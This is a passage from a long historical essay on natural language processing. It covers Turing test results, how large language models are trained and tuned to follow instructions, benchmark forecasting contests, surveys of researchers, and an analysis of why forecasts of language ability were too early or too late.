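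His point still holds. GPT-4o could translate, summarize and answer questions, while ELIZA could only rearrange the user's words, yet the test could not distinguish them. Turing's 70 percent threshold is also a low standard. Interrogators on Prolific correctly told the human from ELIZA 73 percent of the time, so a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of meeting it.

But gullibility is a poor explanation for the scores of the best models. The interrogators who failed to catch them caught ELIZA in more than three quarters of games, and in 83 percent in the longer version. Interrogators also had to choose between the machine and a human witness, and someone who over-attributes intelligence to everything would do so to both. Some of those who judged ELIZA to be the human had not found it intelligent. They chose it because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect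 of an AI.

The more serious objection is that the test can penalize ability. In 1991 a woman seemed like a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare. In 2025 interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something. To pass, a model has to avoid showing most of what it can do, as Turing's imagined machine perhaps did when it added slowly and got the wrong answer. Bergen's view that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead of intelligence seems right. A pass shows that a model has at least a certain command of ordinary conversation, but not how far its ability exceeds that minimum.

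That floor is much higher than it was for ELIZA or Goostman. Finns write differently in casual messages and in formal prose, and published text contains less of the casual kind. In 23 exchanges in Segersven and Henttonen's test, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only 2 of those judgments were correct, and 6 were too unsure to count. In the other 15, the model had written the colloquial Finnish.

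## Large language models and the forecasts that fell short

GPT-4.5, when given a suitable prompt, passed for a person in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and the same model could translate, summarize and write computer programs. Ten years earlier, each of those tasks had its own researchers, training data and systems. A single kind of network, trained mainly to predict text, replaced most of those systems within about five years. This surprised many forecasters and much of the field.

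### One network for many tasks

The training goal is the one that Candide's language model already had, which is to make real text more probable. For each word, the training program computes a penalty from p, the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next:

penalty = −ln p

The penalty is 4.6 if p was 0.01 and 0.7 if p was 0.5. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions of words. Nobody has to label the text, because the answers are already in it.

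An n-gram model can lower this penalty only by counting short runs of words. A network that takes in hundreds of words can lower it further by learning what researchers used to treat as separate tasks. If a film review reads "I walked out after an hour. Number of stars:", a good guess at the next word depends on whether the review is favorable. Guessing the word after "The French for cheese is" depends on knowing French, and guessing the words that follow a long article and the phrase "In short" depends on knowing what the article said.

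BERT used a variant of this idea. Google's researchers hid about 15 percent of the words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, and trained the network to restore them from the words on both sides. This made it better at analyzing text than at writing it. Developers still needed labeled examples to fine-tune BERT for each task, but they no longer had to design a new system each time. OpenAI's first GPT model, released four months before BERT, predicted the next word, so it could also write text.

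GPT-3, released in June 2020, often let users skip fine-tuning. It had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. A user could type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model would continue the pattern by translating it, without any change to its weights. With 32 examples of each task in the prompt, the same unaltered model did all eight SuperGLUE tasks and averaged 71.8. This was about the same as the best BERT model the benchmark's designers had tested, but far below the best fine-tuned system of the time.

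### Learning to follow instructions

A model that only continues text is awkward to use. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since many web pages contain lists of assignments, but it doesn't help the user.

In early 2022 OpenAI described how it had adapted GPT-3 to instructions. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained another network to give each answer a score s that would predict the rankings:

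P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If answer A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88 percent of the time. In the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model wrote new answers, the scoring network graded them, and a program adjusted the model's weights to raise the grades while keeping the model close to the original.

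Contractors preferred the answers of an adapted model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The adaptation used very little data compared with the original training, so it probably taught the model few new facts. It mostly got the model to use what it had already learned when asked. It also had a drawback that people who evaluate translations would have recognized. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that people who rate text without clear guidance tend to favor fluency over accuracy, and a model trained on their ratings learns to do the same.

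ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022, applied much the same method to a newer model and to conversation. It was a modest technical step, but it was free and anyone could use it without knowing how to write a prompt full of examples.

### Summarizing a news story, before and after

For decades, most summarizing programs picked out sentences from the original. A well-known method from 2005, SumBasic, assumes that important words are repeated. In a simple version, the program ignores words like "the" and gives each remaining word a probability, which is its share of all the words left. A sentence's score is the average for its words. Here is an invented four-sentence story:

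| Sentence | Score | Score after the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Monday to close the bridge. | 0.078 | Chosen |
| Engineers found cracks in the bridge in March. | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Repairs will cost the council $4 million. | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| "I cross it every day," said one resident. | 0.056 | 0.056 |

"Council" and "bridge" each account for 2 of the 18 words, so the program first picks the sentence that contains both. To avoid repetition, it then squares the probability of every word it has used, which lowers the probability of "bridge" from 0.11 to 0.012. The sentences about the cracks and the cost now score lower because they mention the bridge and the council, so the program picks the resident's remark second, even though it is the least informative sentence in the story.

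The method works better on longer texts, where repetition is a more reliable clue. But in NIST's 2001 and 2002 evaluations, no system summarized single news articles significantly better than a program that copied the article's opening, and the organizers dropped the task.

Today a user can paste the story into a language model and ask for a one-sentence summary, which might be, "The council will close the bridge after engineers found cracks that will cost $4 million to repair." This summary combines three sentences and leaves out the resident. Writing a new sentence is also riskier than copying one, because nothing in the story states that the cracks were the reason for the closure or that the $4 million is for repairing them.

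In 2019 OpenAI researchers got summaries from GPT-2 by adding "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") to the end of an article. By the usual automatic score, the results were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. In 2023 Tianyi Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to summarize news articles, and people rated the best language model's summaries about as highly as the writers'. Zhang's team also found that training on instructions mattered more than model size.

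### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had the forecasting company Hypermind run a contest to predict future benchmark scores, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were written tests for language models. MATH has problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. The forecasts in this table are from 2021, except the last, which is from the summer of 2022.

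| Test | Date | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH | June 2025 | 52% | About 97%, on a sample of 500 problems |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MMLU | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The best MATH score at the time of the first forecasts was 6.9 percent. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50 percent by 2025. Someone had told his group that the test was pointless because it was far too hard for models.

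The first row exaggerates the forecasters' error because Google published the 50.3 percent result on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7 percent, and the same forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score of 50 percent for another three years, so they badly misjudged the speed of progress regardless of the closing date. Their errors on MMLU did not depend on the closing date.

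Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He was slightly too optimistic about MATH and somewhat too pessimistic about MMLU, but both results were well within his range. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. After the first year, he thought experts were even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. After the second, he thought they were better, and suggested that what he had earlier counted as expert opinion came from hallway conversations, where nobody tries very hard to be accurate.

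A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 people, some of them experts in AI or other fields and some "superforecasters" with strong records on other subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities they gave to the results that language models went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
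| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

QuALITY consists of questions about passages of several thousand words, and is the closest of the three to a pure test of language. The experts had given the actual result a nearly 50% chance, so it cannot have surprised them much. Forecasters were further off on mathematics and general knowledge than on reading.

### What AI researchers expected

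Surveys of AI researchers give a longer record. In the spring of 2016, 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences estimated when various tasks would become feasible. The dates below come from the median estimates in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The outcomes are approximate because nobody has formally tested most of these statements.

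| Task, shortened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2023 | Perhaps 2025 |
| Translate most text as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About on time for widely spoken languages |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | Still doubtful in noisy meetings |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2024 | Late |
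| Write a high school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Apparently not yet |

The respondents' forecasts were good overall. Their date for the essay was about three years too late, since OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. Their date for translation was about right, but they were too optimistic about telephone banking. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-center jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks and admitted it had misjudged its need for the staff.

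The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 also made more accurate forecasts about language than the specialists in Hanson's poll, though the tasks in their survey were much narrower than Hanson's question.

Forecasts for writing moved earlier once language models improved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers expected an AI-written bestseller in 2034. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which had 2,778 respondents in the fall of 2023, and compares its answers with those from 2022. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys and later for 11, with an average shift of one year.

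After a year with ChatGPT, researchers evidently changed their minds much more about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though the research in that period, including BERT and GPT-3, made ChatGPT possible.

Such distant dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, however, and the wording shifted the forecasts more than ChatGPT did. Respondents who were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task gave a combined answer 17 years away. Those who were asked for the probability in fixed future years gave answers that put the same milestone 34 years away.

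Some forecasts were still too optimistic. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* judged mostly false. Other forecasters seem to have learned from their earlier errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for a set of benchmarks in mathematics, programming and computer use were mostly close, though the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Forecasters could still be too cautious, however. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, one reports that her January prediction of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low by early March.

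### What NLP researchers thought of scaling

In May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and five months before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted to agree |
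|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should make more use of neighboring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

Respondents overestimated the share of their colleagues who believed in scaling by 30 percentage points, the largest error in the survey. Many skeptics must have thought their majority was much smaller than it was. Respondents were almost exactly right about how the field split on whether language models can understand language, perhaps because people had been arguing about it in public since Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment.

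It would be unfair to count the 17 percent as a failed forecast, because the statement covered any important problem and all the computing power that might exist this century. Someone could reject it and still have expected something like ChatGPT. Half the respondents also thought that explicit representations of grammar or meaning, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary for some important problems. That prediction looks doubtful so far, since the leading models have no such representations built in, but it has no deadline. Thirty percent expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall to half their peak or less by 2032. That could still happen, but funding has risen so far.

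The results cover 327 people, only about 5 percent of those eligible. Most worked at universities, 58 percent were in the United States, and Twitter was the most common way they had heard of the survey. Researchers in industry, who were already building larger models, might well have answered differently.

### How the field took the change

Some researchers recognized how capable large language models were becoming when they tried GPT-3. In Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history, based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers, Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania describes testing the model on his former students' dissertation topics. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave GPT-3 logic questions he expected it to fail, to show his group that it had only memorized things.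 After several attempts, he conceded that it was "much more than a party trick."

After ChatGPT's release, many of the problems that researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day, said Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI. At a major conference the following week, people asked each other whether it would be the last. The linguist Tom McCoy told Quanta that ChatGPT had ended entire types of research, whereas a rival's result normally ends a single project. Potts gave the example of sentiment classification, deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, which had become peripheral after he had once worked on it a great deal. Some doctoral students formed support groups. The company Hugging Face dismissed part of its research team and told the rest to build language models or adapt them to follow instructions.

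For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The interviewees described a cycle in which researchers rush to apply an important new method to every available task. When the easy results run out, they study its flaws and look for something better. This account is very close to Sondheimer's 1987 complaint about fashion.

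The interviewees thought that this cycle had gone further than earlier ones. In 2021, 46.7 percent of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than a fifth of the archive's papers in a single year, and one of them introduced the Transformer. Researchers now shared software and even trained models, so a new student could start getting results in a few weeks instead of six months. It also became harder to try anything else. One interviewee said that a paper that breaks with the dominant approach gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days."

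Both sets of interviews leave out people who gave up. Gururaja and colleagues required at least three publications, and most of their interviewees worked in Western countries, at well-funded universities or companies. Their accounts are better evidence of what happened to research topics than to careers.

Some researchers did not agree that the problems were gone. Anna Rogers, who edits the field's shared peer review system, told Quanta that she did not think anyone had solved language, so she was not upset. Bender called the turn to chatbots a dead end. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India said that Indian developers had first planned to put a translation system in front of an English model. The system would translate a mathematics problem about dividing a key lime pie into correct Hindi, but most Hindi speakers would not know what a key lime pie was. She saw this as a reason to work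 on models that adapt such examples to the culture.

### Who deserves the credit

One view is that large language models came from within NLP. Saphra and colleagues begin their history with a 2005 talk by Franz Och about Google's huge n-gram models. Lopez, one of the four, was in the audience, where academics worried about their grant applications and doctoral students about their unfinished dissertations. The scene resembles the conference after ChatGPT's release so closely that it is hard to argue that the idea of scale came from outside the field.

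Large language models also inherited techniques from earlier research. Next-word prediction came from speech recognition, and attention came from translation, the first task the Transformer's designers tried. In 2006 a group led by Schwenk put a neural language model into a statistical translation system, but the idea caught on only when Jacob Devlin and colleagues revisited it in 2014 and won a best paper award. Devlin later led the work on BERT. Scores on the field's evaluations convinced others that the models worked.

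The first argument for crediting large language models to outsiders is that their design drew on little knowledge of language. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Quanta that Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Transformer's inventors, stressed this point about the Transformer at a workshop, and that the audience mostly concluded it was "all just hacks." Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the Transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, though he had not realized how well such a model could work with enough data. Sam Bowman, who ran benchmarks at New York University before joining Anthropic, said that GPT-3 "was not really coming from the NLP community," and that academics had never been closely involved with the people in industry who did the early work on scaling.

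Saphra and colleagues argue that neural networks prevailed when they did because chipmakers could no longer speed up ordinary processors as easily and turned to chips that do many simple calculations at once. Researchers then used graphics chips of this kind to train networks. Saphra and colleagues also concede that years of work on grammar and meaning had no lasting effect on Google's statistical translation system.

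The evaluations gave researchers a way to show that neural networks worked, but some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed complained that from the early 2000s funders wanted better scores every year and neglected ideas that did not immediately deliver them, including neural networks. Others thought the same pressure had rightly ended work on elegant methods that performed badly.

NLP and speech research probably deserve most of the credit for the prediction task, attention, and the tests that exposed weak ideas. Machine learning researchers supplied the methods for training large networks. The companies deserve credit for deciding to spend heavily on scale, which most NLP researchers in the 2022 survey would probably have advised against. But these groups overlapped. Devlin and Och had both built translation systems before they worked at Google, so it makes little sense to treat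 Google's contribution as coming from outside NLP.

Saphra and colleagues also use the parallel with 2005 to encourage academics. Commercial systems dominated translation into English for several years after Och's talk, but in 2013 a university group won convincingly with modest hardware and an efficient program for n-gram models. This part of the parallel has fit less well, because although small laboratories can now run models like BERT on a laptop, no university trains models that compete with the leading ones.

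### Language ability in late 2026

A leading model can now translate, summarize, answer questions and converse in dozens of languages, usually about as well as a competent professional and much faster. On ordinary English text, it seldom fails because it misread a sentence. Its remaining weaknesses show up mostly when someone measures a particular kind of error over many cases.

Summaries written by large language models read well but can overstate the findings they report. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A typical error was to turn a result about the patients in one study into a claim about patients in general. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as those by human experts to contain such broad generalizations. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking the models for accuracy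 did not help.

Long conversations cause another kind of error. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks, with the instructions either provided all at once or revealed bit by bit by a simulated user, as people often do. Average performance was 39 percent lower when the instructions came bit by bit. The models tended to guess the missing details early and then stick with the guess.

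Developers have released several generations of models since both experiments. Current models may do better, although those released in 2026 still often failed the negation tests.

The largest gap is between languages. Google Translate covered 243 languages after an expansion in June 2024, or 3 to 4 percent of the roughly 7,000 spoken. Those 243 include the first languages of most of the world's population, but thousands of smaller languages still have too little text to train or test a system.

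## Why forecasts of language ability missed in both directions

People have been predicting dates for advances in language technology since 1950, and many of these forecasts can now be checked. In the last column of this table, "too early" means the date passed before the predicted event happened, and "too late" means the event happened before the date.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast, shortened | Due | Outcome | Forecast date |
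|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Interrogators identify the machine at most 70% of the time | About 2000 | 2025 | 25 years too early |
| Léon Dostert | 1954 | Machine translation in important areas of several languages | 1957–59 | Rough Russian translation by the mid-1960s, broad services from the 2000s | Decades too early |
| R. Ross Macdonald | 1967 | "Freely usable" machine translation | 1971–72 | Mid-2000s | About 35 years too early |
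| Speech researchers (median) | 1997 | A ten-minute call with an unnoticed machine | 2050 | Probably possible by 2026 | At least 24 years too late |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Translating telephones in common use | 2009 | About 2024 | 15 years too early |
| Speech researchers (median) | 2003 | Telephones that translate between callers | 2030 | About 2024 | 6 years too late |
| Bill Gates | 2008 | More searches by speech than by keyboard | 2013 | Not by 2026 | Too early |
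| Geoffrey Pullum | 2013 | Language processing delayed "another decade or so" | About 2023 | Late 2022, judged by output | About right |
| Claire Cardie's estimate, extended at constant speed | 2013 | Human-level language ability | 2093 | Much of it by 2026 | Probably decades too late |
| Machine learning researchers (median) | 2016 | A history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
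| Machine learning researchers (median) | 2016 | Telephone banking as good as a human operator's | 2024 | Still unreliable in 2025 | Too early |
| Hypermind's forecasters | 2021 | 52% on the MATH benchmark | June 2025 | 50% in June 2022 | About 3 years too late |

These forecasts are not a random sample. Bold forecasts are more likely to be published and remembered, and the gloomy ones from 1997 nearly disappeared because the speech researchers agreed not to publish them. Of the six people who volunteered a date, five were too early, and Pullum, who was complaining, was about right. Four of the five group medians were too late. A footnote in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests that experts who publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field. Its only evidence is a 1973 survey by Donald Michie, in which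 most computer scientists apparently thought human-level AI was more than 40 years away. The field's reputation for overpromising may therefore partly reflect which researchers made public forecasts.

### Generalizing from small demonstrations

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave an early explanation of why forecasts ran ahead of results. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) found that researchers in game playing, problem solving and translation had a dramatic early success with simple tasks, made confident predictions, and then got stuck. Two of them had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal." Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the term "first-step fallacy" to the logician Yehoshua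 Bar-Hillel, who had seen the fallacy in translation. Translation researchers thought a working system was close because they had quickly solved many problems, but those problems were the easiest ones.

The fallacy fits Dostert very well but not Turing, who had no program to generalize from. It is also much easier to identify afterward. GPT-2's summaries in 2019 were barely better than sentences picked at random, and anyone who had dismissed them as tree climbing would have been wrong within four years. A forecaster can do better by asking what the next step requires. In 1954, people had to write more codes by hand for every new kind of sentence, whereas Candide and GPT-2 could improve with more text and computing. Dostert could have learned a lot by testing his program on a few sentences his team had not prepared for.

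Dreyfus himself predicted that digital computers would never handle natural language. He argued that a word's meaning depends on its context, but that context consists of other words whose meanings depend on their own contexts. A computer that had to settle every meaning exactly before going on could therefore never start. People, in his view, avoid this circle by leaving meanings vague until they need to be precise.

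Current language models also avoid it, and they run on digital computers. A Transformer starts with a rough list of numbers for each word and revises it over many rounds, using the other words each time, so it doesn't have to settle any word's meaning before the others. Dreyfus had quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that translation might need a machine whose components lack simple, easily described functions. This describes a neural network fairly well, but Dreyfus did not foresee that a digital computer could run one.

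In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments" and mocked his claim that a computer-controlled arm would be too slow for ping-pong. Armstrong and colleagues call his 1965 paper very prescient about the difficulties, but say that he pushed his predictions to extremes. Dreyfus had generalized from early failures, much as his opponents had from early successes.

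### What people find easy, and what sentences leave out

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) blames overconfident predictions on four common fallacies. One, according to the summary of Mitchell's talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), is assuming that what is easy for people is objectively easy. Talking, for example, looks simpler than chess because children learn to talk in a few years without lessons.

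Armstrong and colleagues find a similar mistake in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organizers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on one or more problems, including getting machines to use language. Computers already did calculations that took people great skill, so the organizers had no obvious reason to expect parsing English to be harder.

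This explanation doesn't fit Dostert well. He had organized the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials and is unlikely to have thought translation was easy. The same fallacy can also lead forecasters to expect progress later than it comes. Most people cannot solve the problems in MATH, and forecasters expected them to be hard for machines too. Their forecasts in the 2022 tournament were further off for MATH than for reading.

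Another explanation is that language leaves out what readers already know. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (Lee, 2003) analyzes a 1985 advertisement by the aerospace company McDonnell-Douglas, which promised "a computer that understands you like your mother." This could mean that the computer understands you as well as your mother does, that it understands you as well as it understands her, or that it understands that you like her. A speech recognizer also has to rule out "your lie cured mother." People choose the intended meaning immediately because they know what advertisements are for. Without knowing the situation, even a careful reader can't tell whether "Copy the local patient files to disk" refers to local patients or local files.

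Ambiguity of this kind caused much of the trouble with translation in the 1960s. It played no part in the failure of Gates's forecast about voice search, which was wrong because people preferred to type. It also explains why the work was hard better than it explains why forecasters missed the difficulty, since Bar-Hillel and others had pointed it out by 1960. Many who took the problem seriously concluded that someone would have to write down a vast amount of knowledge about the world, and few expected a program to pick up so much of it by predicting text.

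### Promises and products

Many forecasters had something to gain from optimism. Macdonald directed the translation project whose success he was predicting, and Kurzweil had founded a speech recognition company. But Turing was optimistic too, and he had no commercial interest in his forecast. The speech researchers surveyed in 1997 wanted funding, yet they gave pessimistic dates and then withheld them from funders. The incentive affected what they said publicly more than what they believed.

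In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested a cynical version of this explanation on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The theory is that experts pick a date 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to hold them to it. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. But so were 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39 percent), and most journalists and amateurs had no research grants to protect. Perhaps people say 20 years when they expect something but can't see how it will happen.

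Forecasters can also be right about a technique and wrong about when people will use it. Robert Dale gives several examples of the delay between research and use in *NLP commercialisation in the last 25 years* (2019). Two IBM researchers published papers in the early 1980s on Epistle, a grammar checker that analyzed sentence structure, and later built the checker that Microsoft put into Word in 1997. Word had so little competition that Microsoft had hardly any reason to improve the checker until Grammarly appeared in 2009. Statistical translation took about as long to get from IBM's first papers to Google's website. Cost was another obstacle. Dragon's 1990 dictation program cost $9,000 and still required a pause after every word.

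This delay explains why speech researchers' forecasts for voice recognition in homes were about ten years too early. It can't explain Dostert's forecast, because no laboratory had built a general translation system. The delay has also become much shorter. Google added the attention mechanism to its translation service two years after researchers published the method, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within a year of describing how it trained models to follow instructions. A forecaster who assumed a 15-year delay, based on Word and Google Translate, would have expected ChatGPT far too late.

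### Church's low-hanging fruit

By 2011 statistical methods had become dominant, and Kenneth Church, who had helped lead the shift to them, was worried about what would come next. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he wrote that his generation had picked the "low hanging fruit," meaning facts about language that short runs of words can capture, and that the next generation would have to deal with the rest.

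One of his examples, from Noam Chomsky, is "The man who said that S, is arriving today," where S can be any sentence. The verb has to be "is" because "man" is singular, but a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't use "man" to choose the verb.

Another example comes from comments that AT&T's telephone operators had collected. An insult like "Mickey Mouse" was bad news for AT&T if it described AT&T and good news if it described a competitor. Suppose that praise works the other way around. Many programs classified text by adding up fixed weights, so let an insult contribute a, a mention of AT&T contribute b, and every comment start from c:

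| Comment | Should be | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Insult to a competitor | Good | a + c |
| Praise for AT&T | Good | b + c |
| Insult to AT&T | Bad | a + b + c |
| Praise for a competitor | Bad | c |

The two good comments have a total score of a + b + 2c, and so do the two bad ones. So no weights can put both good comments above zero and both bad ones below it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this objection to simple neural networks in 1969. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem, because a unit in that layer can respond to the combination of insult and target.

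Church drew the field's history as a pendulum swinging between empiricism (learning from data) and rationalism (building in structure), changing direction every 20 years or so. He suggested, with a question mark, that the 2010s would bring a return to rationalism, though he admitted that he had drawn the curve to make a point, not fitted it to data. He expected translation systems to use "richer and richer linguistic representations," and speech recognizers to need a better treatment of stress, which falls on different syllables in "politics" and "political."

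Church's diagnosis has held up better than his forecast. N-grams did fail to capture long-distance relations, and a Transformer can connect "is" to "man" directly. But the Transformer has no built-in grammar, and translation systems came to use fewer explicit linguistic representations. Church and Liberman concede that the next generation did rebel, but by reviving connectionism. They also regret the pendulum metaphor, because rival ideas usually coexist.

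Church's forecast erred in the opposite direction from Dostert's. Progress was much faster in the decade after 2011 than in the one before, though it seems natural to expect a slowdown once researchers have solved the easy problems. How hard a problem is depends on the method, and long-distance agreement was hard for n-grams. Church advised teaching students plenty of linguistics and the weaknesses of popular methods. Teaching those weaknesses still seems right, but a student in 2011 who wanted to be ready for BERT would have done better to take a course on neural networks than one on linguistics.

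### Why later forecasts fell short

Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, offers a simple diagram to explain the common saying that short-term forecasts are too optimistic and long-term ones too pessimistic. It shows progress as an exponential curve and the forecast as a straight line. The line is above the curve at first, but the curve eventually overtakes it. Here is an invented example in which ability doubles every five years:

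| Years from now | Actual ability | Line at today's rate | Optimist's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 20 | 16 | 3.8 | 11 |

If progress is accelerating, a straight line that continues today's rate is never ahead of it. The optimist's line is ahead for about 15 years only because it starts at more than three times the actual rate. Acceleration can therefore explain why forecast dates end up too late, but the early optimism must have some other cause. Hannun does note that his line extrapolates "optimistically."

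His argument fits the date of 2093, which is based on progress continuing at a constant speed, but not Hypermind's forecasts for MATH. Those forecasters expected progress to accelerate, with a gain of about 6 points by June 2022, 8 more in the following year and 31 in the two years after that, but they were still far too cautious.

The speech researchers would have done better with a crude extrapolation. IBM's error rate on Switchboard halved about every six years between 1995 and 2004. At that speed, it would have fallen from 15.2 percent to the 5.9 percent error rate of Microsoft's transcribers in about 2012, and a system reached that rate in 2016. In 2003, the researchers' median forecast for matching an average transcriber was 2030. They probably had harder recordings than Switchboard in mind, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Grace and colleagues cite a long study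 of political forecasting in which experts also did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

Hannun himself was too cautious. In August 2021 he predicted that voice assistants would improve only incrementally by 2030, because holding a conversation and answering questions on any subject were hard problems. ChatGPT came out 15 months later. He may still be right that these problems will not be "solved" by 2030, depending on what counts as solved, but the improvement has not been incremental.

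Some of this caution came from the field's record. In April 2021 Mitchell listed "conversational companions" with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots as long-promised technologies that had turned out much harder than many people expected. That was a fair summary of the previous 60 years, but it didn't anticipate how much conversational systems would improve over the next two. Personal disappointment is a less convincing explanation. The speech researchers' forecasts look like those of people who had heard too many promises, but in 2009 Moore found no correlation between the researchers' experience and their pessimism. Disappointment also can't explain the caution of the superforecasters of 2022, who had made their reputations on other subjects and were more cautious about language models than the experts were.

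Neglect of scale better explains the missed forecasts in the years just before ChatGPT. Church wrote in *Emerging trends* (July 2022) that networks kept getting larger and that industrial practice was well ahead of theory. Forecasters therefore had no accepted theory of what a network ten times as large could do. Church and Liberman quote the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, who said that when hardware is too slow for an idea, people find ways to dismiss it. Most of the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 thought the field paid too much attention to scale.

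Kurzweil based his forecasts on the growth of computing power and was still 15 years too early about translating telephones, so he does not fit this explanation. Turing neglected scale, but this made his forecast too early, because he thought 125 megabytes would be enough. Forecasters can underestimate how much computing a task needs, as Turing did, or how much a company is willing to buy.

### Whether the standards moved

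Dale jokes that "true AI is whatever we haven't built yet." Many AI researchers have complained more seriously that once a machine can do something, people stop thinking that doing it takes intelligence. The complaint is hard to check, because people seldom record in advance what they would accept as intelligence.

To keep standards from shifting, the computer scientist Paul Armer proposed in the early 1960s that critics and researchers agree on a clearly defined task that only people could do at the time. Dreyfus accepted the challenge in a footnote to his 1965 paper. He listed activities that included solving riddles and translating natural language, and predicted that no digital computer would manage them. Someone who accepts such a task but rejects it after a machine succeeds, without new evidence about how the machine did it or what else it can do, has moved the standard.

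Among the language tests, the Winograd schemas come closest to a standard that was changed after it was met. Once models scored well on them, two of their designers decided that a high score was little evidence of common sense. This was a legitimate revision because they had new evidence: the same models often wrote nonsense elsewhere. But it also commits them to reconsider their judgment for later models, which write much less nonsense.

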